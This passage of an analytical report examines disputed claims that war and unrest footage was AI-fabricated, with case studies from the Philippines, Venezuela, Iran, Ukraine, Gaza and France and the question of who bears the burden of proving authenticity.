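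It is unclear how many people outside the embassy heard the audio. In its *DFA Statement on the Alleged Recording of a Conversation* (2024), the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs referred to "alleged transcripts or audio" and called such recordings "unverifiable". General Romeo Brawner, the armed forces chief, went further, saying that "audio recordings can be manufactured by using deep fakes" and calling the release an apparent influence effort by the Chinese Communist Party. He did not say that anyone had faked this recording, but Manila Bulletin reported his statement under the headline *AFP doubts authenticity of recorded phone conversation between Filipino general, Chinese diplomat* (2024).

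Brawner's words supported the government's existing decision to treat the "new model" as non-existent and keep supplying the ship on its own terms. Other officials were preparing for the possibility that the recording was real. Defence Secretary Gilberto Teodoro said that if the embassy had recorded the call, it had broken the Anti-Wiretapping Law. National Security Adviser Eduardo Año demanded that the government remove the embassy staff responsible. The two positions are compatible, since a fake recording would mean there was no deal and a genuine one would mean a crime, but they are in tension because a wiretapping complaint requires a real call.

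On 22 May, Carlos told a Senate hearing under oath that the Chinese military attaché, whom he knew as Colonel Li, had phoned him in January while he was aboard a navy ship, and that they had discussed ways to reduce tension over the supply runs. He denied making any deal and said the phrase "new model" never came up. He had not consented to being recorded. According to Reuters' *Philippine vice admiral accuses Chinese embassy of secretly recording phone call*, he accused the embassy of releasing the conversation with "malicious twist and manipulation". He said the call lasted three to five minutes, while Chinese officials had said 12.

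After this testimony, it was no longer plausible that the conversation was wholly invented, and the dispute was about what the two men had said. Someone might have added speech to a recording of a short chat, or the embassy might have released an authentic recording of a conversation that Carlos now preferred to play down. Before the hearing, The Diplomat had suggested that China, deliberately or not, had treated a casual talk as a binding agreement. A voice comparison would not help distinguish between these explanations, because the recording would contain Carlos's voice in all three cases.

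The hearing did not settle the question. Senator Francis Tolentino had said beforehand that it would focus on whether wiretapping had taken place, Malaya reported. Carlos gave further details only in a closed session, the Chinese ambassador did not attend, and the senators suspended the hearing without disclosing what the two men had said. Abasola reported in *Ex-Wescom chief on secret deal with China* that a justice department lawyer, Fretti Ganchoon, told the senators there had been wiretapping but her department was unsure whether the transcript was authentic.

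No one else publicly took up the task. Daily Tribune's *Phone call, yes; new model, no* (2024) reported that the foreign ministry said it had no authority to investigate and that a navy spokesman said there was no need to look into Carlos's dealings with China. The justice secretary had ordered the National Bureau of Investigation to examine the wiretapping, and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had told law enforcement agencies to look into the leaked recording. Neither order appears to have led to a published forensic finding.

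The military had replaced Carlos as head of Western Command. Teodoro called this an administrative decision, but a Chinese spokesman said that it proved there had been an agreement. The military might also have dismissed Carlos for holding an unauthorised conversation, so the dismissal is weak evidence of an agreement. *Philippines-China wiretapping row hits stalemate as Filipino commander denies making 'new deal'* (Cepeda, 2024) quotes the security analyst Collin Koh, who called the two governments' competing narratives a "stalemate" and expected neither to change its conduct.

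### Why the Bangladeshi claim ended and the Philippine one did not

The Bangladeshi investigators could take the clips from the agency that had recorded them and collect the call records too. In the Philippine case, the attaché's embassy presumably held the original, and diplomatic immunity protected both the embassy and its staff. Releasing the full file would have let China prove its account, but it would also have given Manila the evidence of wiretapping. The Anti-Wiretapping Law may have discouraged outside testing as well, because a newsroom that sent a copy to a laboratory could have been committing an offence. The law, as quoted in the Philippine Senate's *P.S. Res. No. 1023* (2024), forbids anyone to knowingly possess a secret recording of a private conversation or play it for others, with an exception for certain criminal cases.

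If the call went over an ordinary phone network, Philippine investigators could still check the phone company's records, which should show whether it lasted 12 minutes or four. A 12-minute entry would have damaged Carlos's account, and a four-minute one would have strongly suggested that somebody had added material. The Daily Star did a similar check on Taposh's number.

The authorities also differed in power and in motive. The tribunal in Dhaka had to decide whether to use the recording, and its decision had legal force whether or not Hasina's party agreed. The examiners who agreed about Thiagarajan's second clip had no such power over him. In Manila the senators could question Carlos but could not compel the Chinese ambassador to attend. The Philippine government also did not need to know whether the recording was genuine. Its foreign ministry held that only the president could approve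 such an agreement, so the agreement would have bound nobody even if the recording was real.

Time and political defeat probably mattered as much as forensic skill. The tribunal gave its verdict sixteen months after the 18 July call, when the uprising was long over. If the clip had leaked on 19 July 2024, Hasina's government would have controlled the monitoring centre and the police laboratory, and soldiers would have had to decide whether to obey her while the claim of fabrication was unresolved. The change of government in Dhaka opened the archive, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive.

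The people who doubted these recordings were often the weaker side, and they had good reasons. Hossain was defending an absent client against evidence that her opponents' police had certified. The Philippine officials faced a much stronger rival that had secretly recorded one of their admirals and given the recording to selected newspapers. Distrust of such a source is sensible even when the recording turns out to be real. The foreign ministry's word "unverifiable" expressed that distrust and remained accurate after Carlos testified. Brawner's own admiral undercut his remark about deepfakes two weeks later by confirming that the call had taken place.

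## Case reports: claims about strike and battle footage between states

Vice Admiral Carlos knew what he had said on the phone, but a government that disputes an enemy's footage of an explosion or an advance often has nobody at the scene, and reporters may be unable to get there. Such disputes arose over a US strike on a Venezuelan boat in September 2025, over Iranian war footage in March 2026, and repeatedly in Ukraine between December 2025 and December 2026.

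### Venezuela, September 2025

When Trump posted his footage of the exploding speedboat on 2 September 2025, he said the 11 dead belonged to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, and had been taking drugs to the United States. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, responded by accusing US secretary of state Marco Rubio of lying to Trump and giving him an AI video as "proof", according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's translation of his posts.

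Ñáñez supported his claim by copying out an answer from Gemini. The answer's reasons were that the explosion resembled a "simplified, almost cartoonish animation", that the water looked stylised, and that the picture carried the word "UNCLASSIFIED" and an unfamiliar watermark. These are poor reasons because the US military routinely puts "UNCLASSIFIED" on footage it releases, and a compressed copy of a video shot from high above can lose a lot of realistic detail. Ñáñez also copied Gemini's warning that it could not be certain which tools had made the video, but he introduced the answer with the words "thus proven".

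People on X asked Grok the same question. One reply, quoted in Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump's Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI*, cited stylised explosions and unnatural water and stated that the Defense Department had not released the footage, although the department had posted a video of the strike on X that Tuesday. The reply also mentioned the Venezuelan claim and gave reasons so similar to those in Ñáñez's posts that it may have been repeating him. Chatbots are also unreliable at judging video.

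Reuters checked the video more carefully and drew a more modest conclusion. Stewart, Ali and Holland (2025) reported on 2 September that a manipulation detection tool had shown no evidence of manipulation and that the agency was still verifying the footage. A clean result from one tool does not prove that a video is authentic.

The dead men's neighbours provided better evidence that the strike had happened. On 5 September the Venezuelan newspaper El Nacional (2025) reported that people in San Juan de Unare, a fishing village in the state of Sucre, were mourning. Relatives had named the dead on TikTok and posted photographs and farewells. The newspaper cited a report by the news site El Pitazo that eight of the 11 dead came from the village and three from nearby towns. El Nacional dated the strike to the Monday, a day earlier than Trump did. But the families had no reason to help Trump, and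 they were contradicting their own government.

On state television on Thursday 11 September, the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said of the strike, "They openly confessed to killing 11 people," according to the Reuters report in Baird Maritime's *Targets of US boat strike were not from narco-terrorist gang*. He called the killings murder and said that officials had asked in the towns and found that none of the dead were gang members or drug traffickers. Earlier that day President Maduro had announced deployments to 284 "battlefront" locations and said that Venezuela was ready for an armed fight if necessary.

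Cabello treated the American account as a confession, although Ñáñez had called the same account a lie. Both ministers could have been right, since a government can sink a boat and still publish a fake video of it, but Cabello did not argue that. Reuters mentioned the earlier AI claim in its report but no retraction. The government seems to have dropped the claim without withdrawing it, so anyone who had seen only Ñáñez's posts got no correction.

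On 2 September, the claim of AI fabrication let Caracas reject the American account before it had to decide how to respond to a killing. It also let Caracas blame Rubio while sparing Trump. Ñáñez told Rubio to stop trying to put blood on the president's hands. The claim stopped being useful once the government wanted to accuse the United States of murder, because that accusation required the strike to be real. No laboratory settled whether the footage was authentic, and the examiners' findings do not seem to have influenced the change.

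Trump weakened his own side's position by suggesting he might disown inconvenient footage on the same day he was asking other governments to believe his footage of the strike. That day he dismissed the White House window video and spoke of blaming AI if something really bad happened. The remark may have been half a joke, but he had blamed AI before, according to an Associated Press story that ISPR Presence News reposted. In 2023 he accused the Lincoln Project, a group of his opponents, of using AI in an advertisement that showed him stumbling over his words. The group denied it. Ñáñez does not seem to have cited Trump's remark.

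### The Iran war, March 2026

Six months later, on Sunday 15 March 2026, two weeks into the US and Israeli war on Iran, Trump wrote on Truth Social that AI had become "another Disinformation weapon" for Iran. In the post and in remarks to reporters on Air Force One, he gave three examples: Iranian "kamikaze boats", a burning American aircraft carrier and a rally of 250,000 people. Cai (2026), in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*, compared each example with what Reuters knew.

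Trump was wrong when he wrote that the boats "don't exist". Reuters had verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, in which explosive-laden Iranian boats appeared to attack two fuel tankers. At least one crew member died. Someone may also have circulated a fake clip, and Trump did not say which footage he meant, but he denied that the boats themselves were real.

Trump was right that the carrier, the USS Abraham Lincoln, had not burned. Iranian state media had claimed a strike on it, and on 2 March the fact-checking site PolitiFact had published an article headed "Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln". That finding is narrower than Trump's claim of AI fabrication, because a real video with a false caption would also fail to show a strike. Trump also said that Iran had worked "in close coordination" with Western media to spread the story. He gave no evidence,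 and Reuters found that Western outlets had not widely reported the story.

Trump's claims about the rally are harder to judge because he made several at once. He told reporters that AI had made the images of 250,000 Iranians rallying for Mojtaba Khamenei, who had recently become Supreme Leader, and that no such rally had happened. Pro-government crowds did gather in Tehran after Khamenei became leader, and Reuters and many other organisations had published photographs of them. A brief Reuters search found no Western report that used the 250,000 figure. Whether AI made a particular crowd image remains unresolved, because Trump never identified one for examiners to test.

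His general charge was partly true. Tuquero (2026), in a later PolitiFact article on Iranian influence operations, reports that the state-controlled Tehran Times shared an AI-generated picture of an American radar destroyed in Qatar. During the shorter war of June 2025, Iranian state media shared an AI-generated picture of a downed F-35 jet. But Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, who studies Iranian propaganda, told Tuquero that most of it is biased material placed covertly and that it is "rarely wholly invented". If he is right, an Iranian source is a good reason to check a clip but not to assume that AI made it.

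A statement that mixes true and false fabrication claims is hard to rebut. Someone who looks up the carrier and finds that the fire never happened may reasonably assume that Trump was also right about the boats, which he was not. A critic who knows that the tanker attack happened may make the opposite mistake and believe that the carrier burned. Fact-checkers have to assess each claim separately, and few readers will read every finding. Trump's post also mixed AI images with ordinary reporting. He called The Wall Street Journal's story about damage to five American refuelling planes "false reporting", then conceded in the same sentence that one of the five was out of service. He did not suggest that AI had produced the story, but he placed it among examples of things he said were made with AI.

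The threats against broadcasters came before these claims. On Saturday 14 March, Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, threatened to take licences from those that did not "correct course" in covering the war. Trump wrote in a post the next day, which the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker preserves in full, that he was "so thrilled" to see Carr looking at licences, and that outlets behind the carrier story should face treason charges. He had also called for broadcasters to lose their licences well before the war. The fabrication claims gave Carr's threat a new justification, that the broadcasters were passing on an enemy's forgeries.

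On 16 March Trump called Iran a country "based on disinformation" that now also had AI, and on 19 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a press briefing that AI-generated images of the carrier were meant to deceive Iran's own people. By then the administration had closed an FBI task force on foreign influence and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, either of which might have examined such material. Brooking said that the country had effectively made itself "blind to this threat" while the White House was linking any setback in the war to Iranian disinformation.

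### Russian claims about Ukrainian footage

In Ukraine, the disputes are mostly about who holds a town. In late November 2025, Russia's military command said it had taken Kupiansk, in the Kharkiv region, and on 2 December Putin invited foreign journalists to go and look. Ukrainian forces then counter-attacked. On 12 December, President Zelenskyy recorded a video message beside the damaged sign at the entrance to the town.

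The Russian state news agency TASS circulated the claim that Zelenskyy had filmed the video of his Kupiansk visit earlier or that it was a deepfake. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads fakes about Zelensky's visit to Kupiansk* traces the claim to Vasyl Prozorov, a former Ukrainian security officer who had changed sides and who offered no evidence. Ukrinform also has an interest in the dispute, as Ukraine's state news agency. Other Russian outlets presented a clip of a person in front of a green screen as proof. The Ukrainian fact-checking site StopFake identified the clip as an unrelated technology demonstration from 2022 and reported that open-source analysts had matched the location of Zelenskyy's message.

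At Putin's televised question session on 19 December, a questioner said that many people had noticed Zelenskyy's video near the Kupiansk sign was fake, according to the translation accompanying Newsflare's *Putin to Zelenskyy on Kupiansk claim* (2025). Putin replied that he did not follow such things and that Zelenskyy was a talented actor. According to Pohorilov's *Putin responds to Zelenskyy's video near Kupiansk sign* (2025), he added that "they say" the sign looks different now, and asked why Zelenskyy had stood on the doorstep instead of going into the house.

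Putin never said that AI had made the video, or even that it was fake. He let the questioner say so and passed on what others had said about the sign, so he would have had nothing to retract if someone proved the video genuine. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that tracks the front line daily, still read his answer as an attempt to discredit the footage as fake.

Putin's remark about the doorstep was a better argument, because footage of a man at the edge of a town does not show who controls the centre. Other evidence addressed control of the town. ISW judged in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 19, 2025* that Ukrainian forces had liberated a significant part of Kupiansk, and it cited a Ukrainian military observer who said those forces had encircled up to two understrength Russian companies there. In the same broadcast, Putin used the fighting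 at Kupiansk as a reason for Ukraine to end the war, so discrediting the video helped his position in peace talks. Zelenskyy had said the day before that the video was important for Ukraine's partners.

After Moscow claimed control of a town near Kupiansk, a Ukrainian officer posted videos of himself walking there, and Russians accused him of using AI, according to RFE/RL's *'Not AI': Ukraine Fights To Debunk Russia's Battlefield Claims*. On 18 July 2026, Russia's defence ministry itself said that a video of a Ukrainian flag over a building in Kostiantynivka was made with AI. The ministry said that a figure in a window moved unnaturally, that the flag behaved oddly, and that three soldiers kept still with their mouths closed while someone delivered a message, according to *МО* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT.

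An examiner could check those reasons, whereas Prozorov had offered none that could be checked. But the ministry called the video both staged and AI-generated, and the two charges are hard to reconcile because a staged video needs real soldiers. Real footage of three men standing silent while a recorded message plays would also look the way the ministry described. Nobody independent appears to have published a test of the clip, and the claim remains unresolved.

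### Russian units that faked their own advances

By July 2026 Russian units and bloggers had been making fake flag videos, which gave the defence ministry a particular reason to know what one looked like. A clip from that month shows a soldier with a Russian flag in Bilyi Kolodiaz, in the Kharkiv region. The pro-war Telegram channel Divgen, which has more than 75,000 subscribers, published it as proof that Russia had taken the settlement. GeoConfirmed, a project that verifies war footage from open sources, found that somebody had added the soldier to real drone footage of the place. The soldier disappears partway through the clip, followed by the flag. Another researcher measured the soldier against a satellite image and found that he would have been three metres wide, according to The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains*.

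A week after the clip appeared, Russia's defence ministry announced that Russian forces had taken Bilyi Kolodiaz. Ukraine's General Staff said those forces were still 10 kilometres away.

GeoConfirmed called this the first case of its kind, but Khomenko reports in *Russia turns to AI-made victory videos as battlefield gains in Ukraine stall* that ISW had already described AI-generated flag-raising videos on 11 May. ISW's fuller study of 10 September, *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026), describes Russian sources increasingly using AI to claim places that Russia had not seized. ISW identified 35 suspect videos from June to August. Detectors linked some of them to commercial video generators such as Seedance and OpenAI's Sora, according to Federalna's *Ruske snage koriste umjetnu inteligenciju za lažno prikazivanje uspjeha na frontu*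 (2026).

These fakes pass geolocation, one of the main methods for checking war footage, in which analysts match a clip's buildings, roads and trees to satellite pictures. Geolocation exposes footage from the wrong place, but in these clips the place is right and only the soldier is fake. Analysts have to examine the figure itself and then check whether other evidence puts Russian troops there.

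Even an authentic video of soldiers holding a flag in a village is weak evidence that their side controls it. Ukrainian officials say that Russian soldiers slip into the edges of villages in pairs to film themselves with a flag, and that Ukrainian troops then kill them.

ISW, Ukrainian officials and the Ukrainian press all have reason to discredit Russian claims, so the most persuasive support for their account comes from pro-war Russians, who gain nothing from embarrassing Russia. On 23 July the Russian channel Donetskaya Pekhota ("Donetsk Infantry") wrote that a commander in the Southern Military District had hidden territorial losses by sending flag videos to the defence ministry, until one showed a soldier whose feet did not touch the ground. The channel did not publish the video. In October another Russian war blogger complained that distorted reports were giving commanders a false picture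 of the front, according to *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026).

False reporting in the Russian army predates these videos. In December 2025 a Ukrainian commander near Kupiansk said false reports of advances had influenced Russian command decisions during a Ukrainian counter-attack. Russian bloggers call these "beautiful reports". With AI generators, an officer can add a picture to a report he might have sent anyway, which makes it harder for a distant general to question.

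Analysts disagree somewhat about who directs the making of the videos. In May ISW thought they belonged to a wider information campaign. In November Daniel Mealie, who leads its geospatial team, still thought so, but judged that individual units were making them on their own initiative. Both can be true if the units make the videos to please their superiors and the ministry then spreads them. The ministry reposted several, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation of 9 November.

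One clip the ministry circulated showed a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region. Field commanders had told Putin in October that they had taken the city, and he had announced its capture. Ruslan Leviev, head of the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, pointed out that the flag suddenly jumps, as if someone had attached it to the pole by its other edge, and said that compression could not explain this. Nearly three weeks after Putin's announcement, Ukrainian forces were still holding their lines in the city.

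An unnamed source told the Financial Times how such a claim moves up the chain of command. An officer boasts to his colonel, who boasts to a general, and the claim reaches the General Staff and then Putin, by which time the troops may be retreating. Staff officers then write orders to hold the place and attack the next one. One unnamed source is weak evidence for this whole account, but the Russian bloggers describe much the same thing.

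The same problem may affect negotiations. On 1 September Putin said that Russian forces had seized Sviatohirsk, a town north of Sloviansk. To support the claim, the defence ministry published one old video and one altered with AI, according to Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch, Sep 3-7, 2026*. The altered video reportedly used footage of the head of the town's military administration and replaced him with a Russian serviceman. On 6 September a Putin aide said that the president had described "significant advances" to Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 6, 2026* called that account exaggerated and said that the Russian military systematically misinforms Putin. If so, he may have misled the envoys without knowing it.

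On 7 September, Andriy Biletskyi, the Ukrainian general who commands the 3rd Army Corps, answered the Sviatohirsk claim by filming himself talking calmly in the town, which he described as a rear area. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 7, 2026* put the nearest Russian forces 13 kilometres away and reported that a Kremlin-affiliated blogger had acknowledged that Putin's claim was false. The officer near Kupiansk had also filmed himself, but was accused of using AI. Biletskyi had the advantage of being in a town far behind the line, where other Russians could see that their army was not nearby.

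On 15 November, a Russian blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka. ISW cited the clip as AI-doctored. According to Katola (2026), in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, the post credited the 3rd Army Corps of the Russian army, which ISW had already linked to suspected fakes.

On 5 December the military analyst Rob Lee said that the Russian command had recently removed a regiment commander in its Central Group of Forces, who had reportedly presented AI-manipulated videos as evidence of advances that never happened. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) cites ISW's caution that, even if the report is true, the dismissal may be an isolated case. The dismissal would still mean that the Russian command had accepted a finding of fabrication and acted on it, which Caracas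 and Washington did not do. The commander's group fights around Dobropillia, where the defence ministry had published its own clip with a doctored flag, but nobody has reported whether that clip was one of the commander's.

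## Case reports: images of civilian deaths and unrest

Someone abroad who doubts a photograph of dead civilians cannot send a patrol to check, as a general can with a flag video. The people who could vouch for the picture are often bereaved, displaced or cut off from the internet.

Social media users called authentic photographs AI-generated after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and again after a strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. In October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said that AI fakes of the French riots were circulating. He was right, but he did not identify any of them.

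### Israel and Gaza, October 2023

In the first days of the war after Hamas's 7 October attack, the official X accounts of Israel and of Netanyahu's office posted a photograph of what they said was the burned body of a baby killed by Hamas. 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* reports that Israel, President Joe Biden and several news outlets had by then said that Hamas beheaded 40 babies. A picture of one burned body could not confirm that claim, and people who doubted it were likely to be suspicious of whatever Israel released next.

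The American commentator Ben Shapiro shared the photograph, and users repeatedly accused him of spreading AI content. Jackson Hinkle, an influencer hostile to Israel, wrote that AI had made it. According to DW's *Fact check* on AI fakes in the war, Hinkle's evidence was a screenshot from a free online detector called AI or Not. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, one post with such a screenshot drew more than 21 million views before it came down.

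Hany Farid told 404 Media that the image showed no sign of AI. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that the same detector classified another copy of the photograph as human-made. The detector's maker then changed its finding to "inconclusive", explaining that somebody had compressed the image and altered it to hide identifying details. The alteration was presumably meant to protect the child's family, but it made the picture harder to authenticate.

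Farid's finding rules out AI, as far as one expert can, but it cannot establish who the child was or how the child died. For that, outsiders depended on Israel's account and on the press. The Jerusalem Post confirmed that the images were real and that the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had seen them in Netanyahu's office on 12 October. The US government, whose decisions mattered most to Israel, therefore did not need an AI detector. The AI label instead gave people who sympathised with one side a reason to set aside evidence of a killing. The ADL doubted that Farid's analysis would persuade them.

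People had good reason to distrust images of the war in October 2023, though mostly not because of AI. Poynter (2023) found that most of the false images fact-checkers had debunked were real footage from Syria, Turkey or an earlier Gaza conflict. It also described a Community Note, a correction written by X users, that wrongly called a graphic image from the war AI-generated. The note later disappeared.

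### Iran, February and March 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern port of Minab. Iranian authorities put the dead at around 170, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, as families buried the children, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labelled the photograph AI-generated, and that later verification confirmed it was authentic.

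The exiles had reasons to distrust the Iranian state, which has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. Now its minister's evidence was dismissed as fabricated too. The state was still making such claims, and within weeks the news agency Tasnim was calling Netanyahu's café video a fake. Some of the people who dismissed the graves may have sincerely believed what they wrote, since the government lies about its own killings and could plausibly lie about killings by its enemies.

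The photograph could be checked without trusting the minister, because the graves were in a known town and people could compare the picture with others of the same ground. The death toll came from the authorities, and an authentic picture of graves does not confirm it. The opposition accounts could have questioned only the toll. Instead, they attacked the photograph, making a claim that others could check and that turned out to be false.

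The claim also suited Washington, although no American official had to make it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that US and Israeli denials of civilian casualties helped create an environment in which people dismissed documentation of war crimes before looking at it. Trump did not cite the graves when he accused Iran of AI disinformation on 15 March, but listeners who already doubted them could easily assume they were another example.

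Fake images were circulating too. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026), an article on fake images from Iran, describes how AI-generated pictures from a news agency called SalamPix fooled international media, including the authors' own employer, DW. One of the pictures showed a protest in Iran. A fake like that may have won the protesters some sympathy abroad, but it also gave the authorities in Tehran a real example to cite the next time they call footage of a crackdown a forgery.

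Doubt about official information had already put Iranians at risk during the war of June 2025. According to Alimardani and Rigot, some Iranians assumed the regime was exaggerating or inventing civilian deaths from Israeli and American strikes until they saw the damage themselves. Some of the evacuation notices Israel sent to Tehran residents were vague or inaccurate, and others arrived in the middle of the night during a communications blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and forged official messages circulated at the same time.

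Residents who mistook a forged alert for a real one might flee onto dangerous roads unnecessarily, and those who mistook a real warning for a forgery might stay in a building that was about to be hit. They had only minutes or hours to decide, too little time for an examiner to help. Alimardani and Rigot do not show that anyone died because of such a mistake, and it would be hard to find out. Still, their account describes people deciding whether to flee, whereas most of the evidence about AI and doubt concerns people commenting from a distance.

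### France, October 2026

Protesters took to the streets in France on 17 October 2026, driven by students' complaints about their schools and wider anger about living costs. Rioting and looting followed in Paris and other cities, and by the evening of 19 October several towns had imposed curfews.

Two foreign leaders campaigning at home took up the subject. Trump told a rally in Kansas that Monday that migrants, jihadists and communists had stormed, looted and burned France, and that the Democrats wanted the same for America. Netanyahu said on the Tuesday that France had given in to an invasion by extremist Islam, according to AFP's Japanese site, AFPBB News (2026).

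Macron answered them in Doha on 21 October. According to an AFP report carried in Noovo Info's *Macron dénonce «des dirigeants qui font campagne»* (2026), he said he had seen no visible foreign interference in the events themselves, but that foreign manipulation of information had led to comments "as unacceptable as they are stupid". He accused leaders in the middle of election campaigns of sometimes naively repeating AI-generated content. "We've seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France," he said, in the translation in ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026). When a reporter asked whether he meant Trump, he replied, "Among others."

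The Associated Press noted, in a story published by ABC News, that Macron did not specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false. AFP's longer quotations contain no example either.

One fake image from the Paris riots showed an elderly couple in their underwear, supposedly after rioters had stripped and robbed them near the presidential palace. Summers reports in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* that an Israeli account posted it to X on 17 October, flagged as AI content. The director of Infos-Israel.News told the BBC that her team had made it with ChatGPT. Other users then shared it without the flag, and an Australian man presented it as real in a video about the riots. The image contained SynthID, an invisible watermark, and two of the figures in it shared one pair of legs. The Paris prosecutor's office said it had received no report of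 such an attack.

The Australian's video also included an image of Paris on fire, supposedly seen from a cockpit. The image had the same kind of watermark and left out the River Seine. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) exposed a third fake, which showed fireworks as well as flags. Full Fact's *Viral imagery of Pink Panther protester in France is AI-generated* (2026) examined pictures and videos of a protester dressed as the Pink Panther and found the watermark in all of them, along with garbled text and material reused from photographs of older protests.

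Macron was therefore right that AI images showed things that had not happened. He also had reason to think that a foreign leader might believe one. An earlier AI video, styled as a news broadcast, had announced a coup in France. According to heise online's *Fake news about coup*, millions watched it and other heads of state believed it. Macron complained that Facebook would not block it.

It is less clear that Trump or Netanyahu repeated a fake this time. The remarks AFP quotes describe a country under attack by migrants and Islamists but mention no particular scene. IsraelInfo (2026), a Russian-language news site in Israel, reported on 19 October that right-wing politicians and bloggers in France, Israel and elsewhere had referred to the picture of the couple in their speeches, but it named none of them. The report supports Macron's general complaint but does not show that it applied to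 either leader.

Macron's answer had another problem. He moved directly from the AI images to the claim that hordes of migrants and Islamists had invaded France, which he called totally false. But the fakes have little bearing on who rioted. Trump could still have blamed migrants if every fake had been exposed on the first day, and a genuine picture of the couple would not have shown who most of the rioters were. The better reply, which did not depend on AI, was that Trump had offered no evidence.

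Macron did not deny the riots, and the violence was well documented. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a critical commentary on his remarks, cites Reuters' reporting of clashes and fires and Le Monde's description of livestreamed looting. The far-right leader Marine Le Pen responded by accusing him of "conspiracy theories", according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis (2026). Macron had given no example to support his claim, and her accusation would have been harder to make if he had shown the picture of the couple and quoted the prosecutor.

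### Charges that name no image

Examiners could disprove claims that the photographs of the burned infant and the Minab graves were AI-made, but nobody could disprove the general claim that AI-made photographs are circulating, because one fake anywhere makes it true. Since generators are now cheap and popular, that claim will be true of almost any riot or war that attracts attention.

A true statement of this kind can still mislead, because listeners have to decide what it covers. A French viewer who heard Macron on 21 October could not tell from his words whether the widely shared footage of people throwing stones at police vehicles was real. Someone who wanted to believe that the police had the weekend under control could assume it was fake, and Macron would have had no false statement to correct.

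The uncertainty also harmed him, because nobody could fully vindicate him even though nobody could show that he was wrong. Two days later, Full Fact confirmed that one set of Pink Panther images was fake, but it could not confirm that he had meant those images. Its verdict covered "these particular images and videos" and did not address whether anyone at the protests had worn the costume.

Popular AI proposes that officials who allege fabrication should name the clip, describe a verification method that others can repeat, and correct the allegation if it proves wrong. Dashti's proposal for the International Criminal Court would require something similar of lawyers. A politician can reasonably object that naming a fake spreads it further, and that nobody can bring a list of fakes to a press conference. The first objection was weak in Macron's case because the images were already well known.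 Full Fact had published its finding on the Eiffel Tower picture two days before he spoke, and Le Monde had discussed the couple and the Pink Panther on the same day. He could have mentioned any one of them in a sentence.

A specific accusation can still be wrong, as Hinkle's was when he named an image and gave a method. Those details let others find the error, but someone has to do the checking.

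### Who has to prove what

Saeed Ismail was 22 when the war drove him out of northern Gaza. When he tried to raise money online to feed his family, accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being AI-generated. Their evidence was the garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Misspelled text is a well-known flaw of AI images, but it is also common on cheap textiles in places where English is used as decoration. Alimardani and Rigot report that he spent hours arguing that he was a real person.

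His accusers had pointed to a specific detail, as a careful critic should. Checking it took them no effort, but answering it fell entirely to a displaced man who needed the time and the donations. Alimardani and Rigot make a similar point about Minab, where the burden fell on the victims of the strike to prove that their deaths and grief were real. The person who makes an accusation normally has to support it, but when the accusation is that an image is fake, audiences often ask the person who took it or appears in it for proof.

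The original file, which could help prove that a photograph is real, is hard to keep in a war. A family that flees may leave behind the phone that holds it, or police may take the phone. During a blackout, even someone who still has the file cannot send it. The picture that reaches an audience abroad may be a compressed copy that a ministry or news agency has cropped or blurred, like the copy of the infant's photograph that the detection tool AI or Not misclassified.

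It is now easier to expose some fakes than to prove that a photograph is real. In October 2026, fact-checkers could find a watermark in the image of the couple because software had put it there. The photograph of the graves had no equivalent mark of authenticity that a reader could check. This difference most helps people who want to show that a particular riot scene never happened, and does almost nothing for a bereaved parent.

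People also judge pictures of the dead by who publishes them. Netanyahu's office published the infant's photograph, and Iran's foreign minister published the one of the graves. Both governments had a war to justify and a reason to want the pictures seen, and hostile audiences judged the pictures accordingly. The exiles would have had much less reason to doubt the picture of the graves if the first one had come from a foreign reporter at the cemetery.

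Audiences still have reason to doubt some pictures of atrocities. The image of the elderly couple was itself a false atrocity story, and it spread while politicians were blaming migrants for the riots. Its publishers would not have been caught if nobody had asked them for proof. Whether it is reasonable to demand proof depends on who is asked. A news site, a ministry or a politician with a large following can be expected to say where a picture came from before using it, and has the staff to find out, unlike a man asking for food money from a tent.

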